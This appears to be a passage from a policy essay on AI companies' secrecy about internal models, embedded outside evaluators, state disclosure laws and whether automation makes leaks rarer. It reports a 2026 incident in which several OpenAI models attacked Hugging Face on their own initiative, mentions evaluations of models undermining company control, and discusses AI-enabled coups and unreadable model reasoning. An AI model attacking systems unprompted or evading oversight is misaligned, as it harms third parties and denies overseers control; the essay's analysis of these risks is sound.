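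AI companies need customers, investors and recruits, so they have stronger reasons than an air force to show what they have built. Kaplan's charts included three models that Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic published this voluntarily. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's similar chart of two weeks earlier, as part of a discussion about how companies could slow down together.

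Companies disclose much less about their methods than about their models' capabilities. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Harold Brown similarly confirmed in 1980 that stealth technology existed but withheld the details of how it worked.

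Competitors also limit how long a secret is worth keeping. They buy similar chips, read the same research and hire from one another. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best model with downloadable weights in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. That comparison leaves out internal models, which may add some months to the leaders' advantage. Still, their lead is short compared with the one the United States had in atomic bombs.

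### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders have been working inside AI companies since the fall of 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR desks, company equipment and access much like an employee's (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

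Anthropic has already used that power heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. But it found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what was missing, a difficulty the CIA also had with satellite photography in 1978.

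OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September 2026, but the program that the company announced two months later appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that will take part:

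- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own safety tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

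*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo Research accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An evaluator who heard about a secret model in conversation would have to keep quiet at first. But if OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Outsiders would then know that there was something to look for. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

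The evaluators are in a position similar to that of the four members of Congress who knew about the U-2 in 1956. They make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model from everyone, but the public may not learn of it any sooner. The evaluators also see only what their agreements cover. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should be able to access or how they should report their findings.

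### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's law, SB 53, a large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model when it releases the model, but not when it trains the model or starts using it internally. The developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so state officials could know about a dangerous internal model long before the public did. Employees who report serious dangers have some protection from retaliation.

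SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan's figures are right, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold, although the strongest may not. Legislators chose the number when outsiders overestimated how much computing leading models need. The federal threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models, but Sacks objected that it could burden smaller developers.

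A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic disagrees with other big technology companies about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. That schedule would limit how long a company could use a dangerous model before an outsider examined it, though the public would still depend on what the evaluator could publish.

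### Will secrets leak, or will fewer people know them?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI companies were hopeless at keeping secrets. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that researchers chatted about their work at parties in San Francisco. Events in 2026 mostly support him. The existence of Claude Mythos and part of Astra's design leaked, and the cryptographic discoveries became public within months even though the NSA was involved.

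All of these secrets came out, however, so they cannot show how many others stayed hidden. The public also learned only that Mythos existed and that Astra used a certain technique, which was not enough to build either one. The existence of an important new model will probably leak within months, but the details a rival would need most may stay secret for longer.

The opposing argument is that AI will soon do much of the work that now requires so many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or speak out. Advanced AI, they argue, could remove this check. If 20 people could run a laboratory that used to need 1,000, the risk that one of them would talk would fall about fiftyfold, assuming each was as likely to talk as before. The AI agents replacing the others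 would not socialise or leave for better-paid jobs at competitors, which are two ways employees spread secrets.

Claude's share of Anthropic's code is some evidence that this has begun. But the people who used to write that code still work at the company and still know what its models can do, and Anthropic acknowledges a gap between today's AI and a system that could design its successor by itself. Outsiders have little way to judge how fast that gap is closing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic admits that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI. The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report concerned the same subject.

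Automation would do less to keep a capability secret from competitors, who can automate their research too and may then make the same discoveries sooner. A smaller staff also would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. The agents that replaced the staff would need access to most of the company's secrets, which would make them worth hacking.

The agents can also reveal a secret through their actions. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. If techniques like recurrent depth make that reasoning harder to read, a company with few human researchers might itself be slow to learn what its models can do.
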